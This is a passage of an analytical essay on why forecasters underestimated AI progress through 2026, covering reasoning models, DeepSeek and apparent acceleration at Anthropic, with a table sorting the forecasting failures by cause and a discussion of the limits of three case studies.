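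There is some evidence that forecasters usually underestimate AI progress. Two weeks before METR's assessment, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. One of their boldest predictions, Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is not due yet. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance.

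### Was it a surprise about AI at all?

The 2026 forecasts look worst if AI caused most of the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that it did, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change. The second could have come from the same improvement in training, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

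This explanation fits the public data well. If it is right, forecasters missed a company catching up rather than AI speeding up its own development. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI explains most of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that view. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, and found that this also fit the points quite well.

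*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are now changing their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew less and less comfortable with that endorsement. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. It did not test whether an automated AI researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field, which may depend on data that only slow work in the real world can provide. Anyone who doubted before November that this would happen soon has no new reason to believe it.

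### Sorting the failures

| | Reasoning models | DeepSeek | Acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data did not exist | No published index combined many tests | No tests showed how fast others could copy reasoning models | No reliable measurement of labour uplift |
| The data were secret | o3's results before December, and OpenAI's role in FrontierMath | DeepSeek's total spending on research | Scores of internal models, and most of METR's best evidence |
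| The data were public but few read them | OpenAI's chart of scores against thinking time | The V3 technical report | Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| People read the data wrongly | They took smaller gains from training as a general slowdown | They took the cost of one training run for the cost of the whole effort | They relied too much on a trial of old tools |

Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, many specialists read the V3 report in December, and only investors and politicians noticed it late. The entry on old tools also depends on METR's central estimate being right.

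A law requiring companies to report would have helped most in 2026, when the best evidence was inside Anthropic. It would have helped very little with DeepSeek, because American law could not easily have compelled a Chinese company to report and the important figures were already public. One employee paid to read technical reports and explain them to officials could have prevented much of the confusion over DeepSeek.

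Three cases are too few to show how often each kind of failure happens. Even if secrecy had been decisive in all three, it might be decisive in only about 37% of surprises, because at that rate three out of three would happen by chance about one time in 20. The cases also aren't independent, because reinforcement learning was important in the first two and possibly the third, and many of the same people made the forecasts.

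The surprises are also a biased sample, since people remember them because someone was wrong. A list of them leaves out the quarters when a trend continued and the warnings of things that did not happen, such as the very fast progress that Greenblatt had thought possible in 2025. To find out how good monitors are, someone would have to record their forecasts on fixed dates and score all of them, including those for periods when nothing unusual happened.
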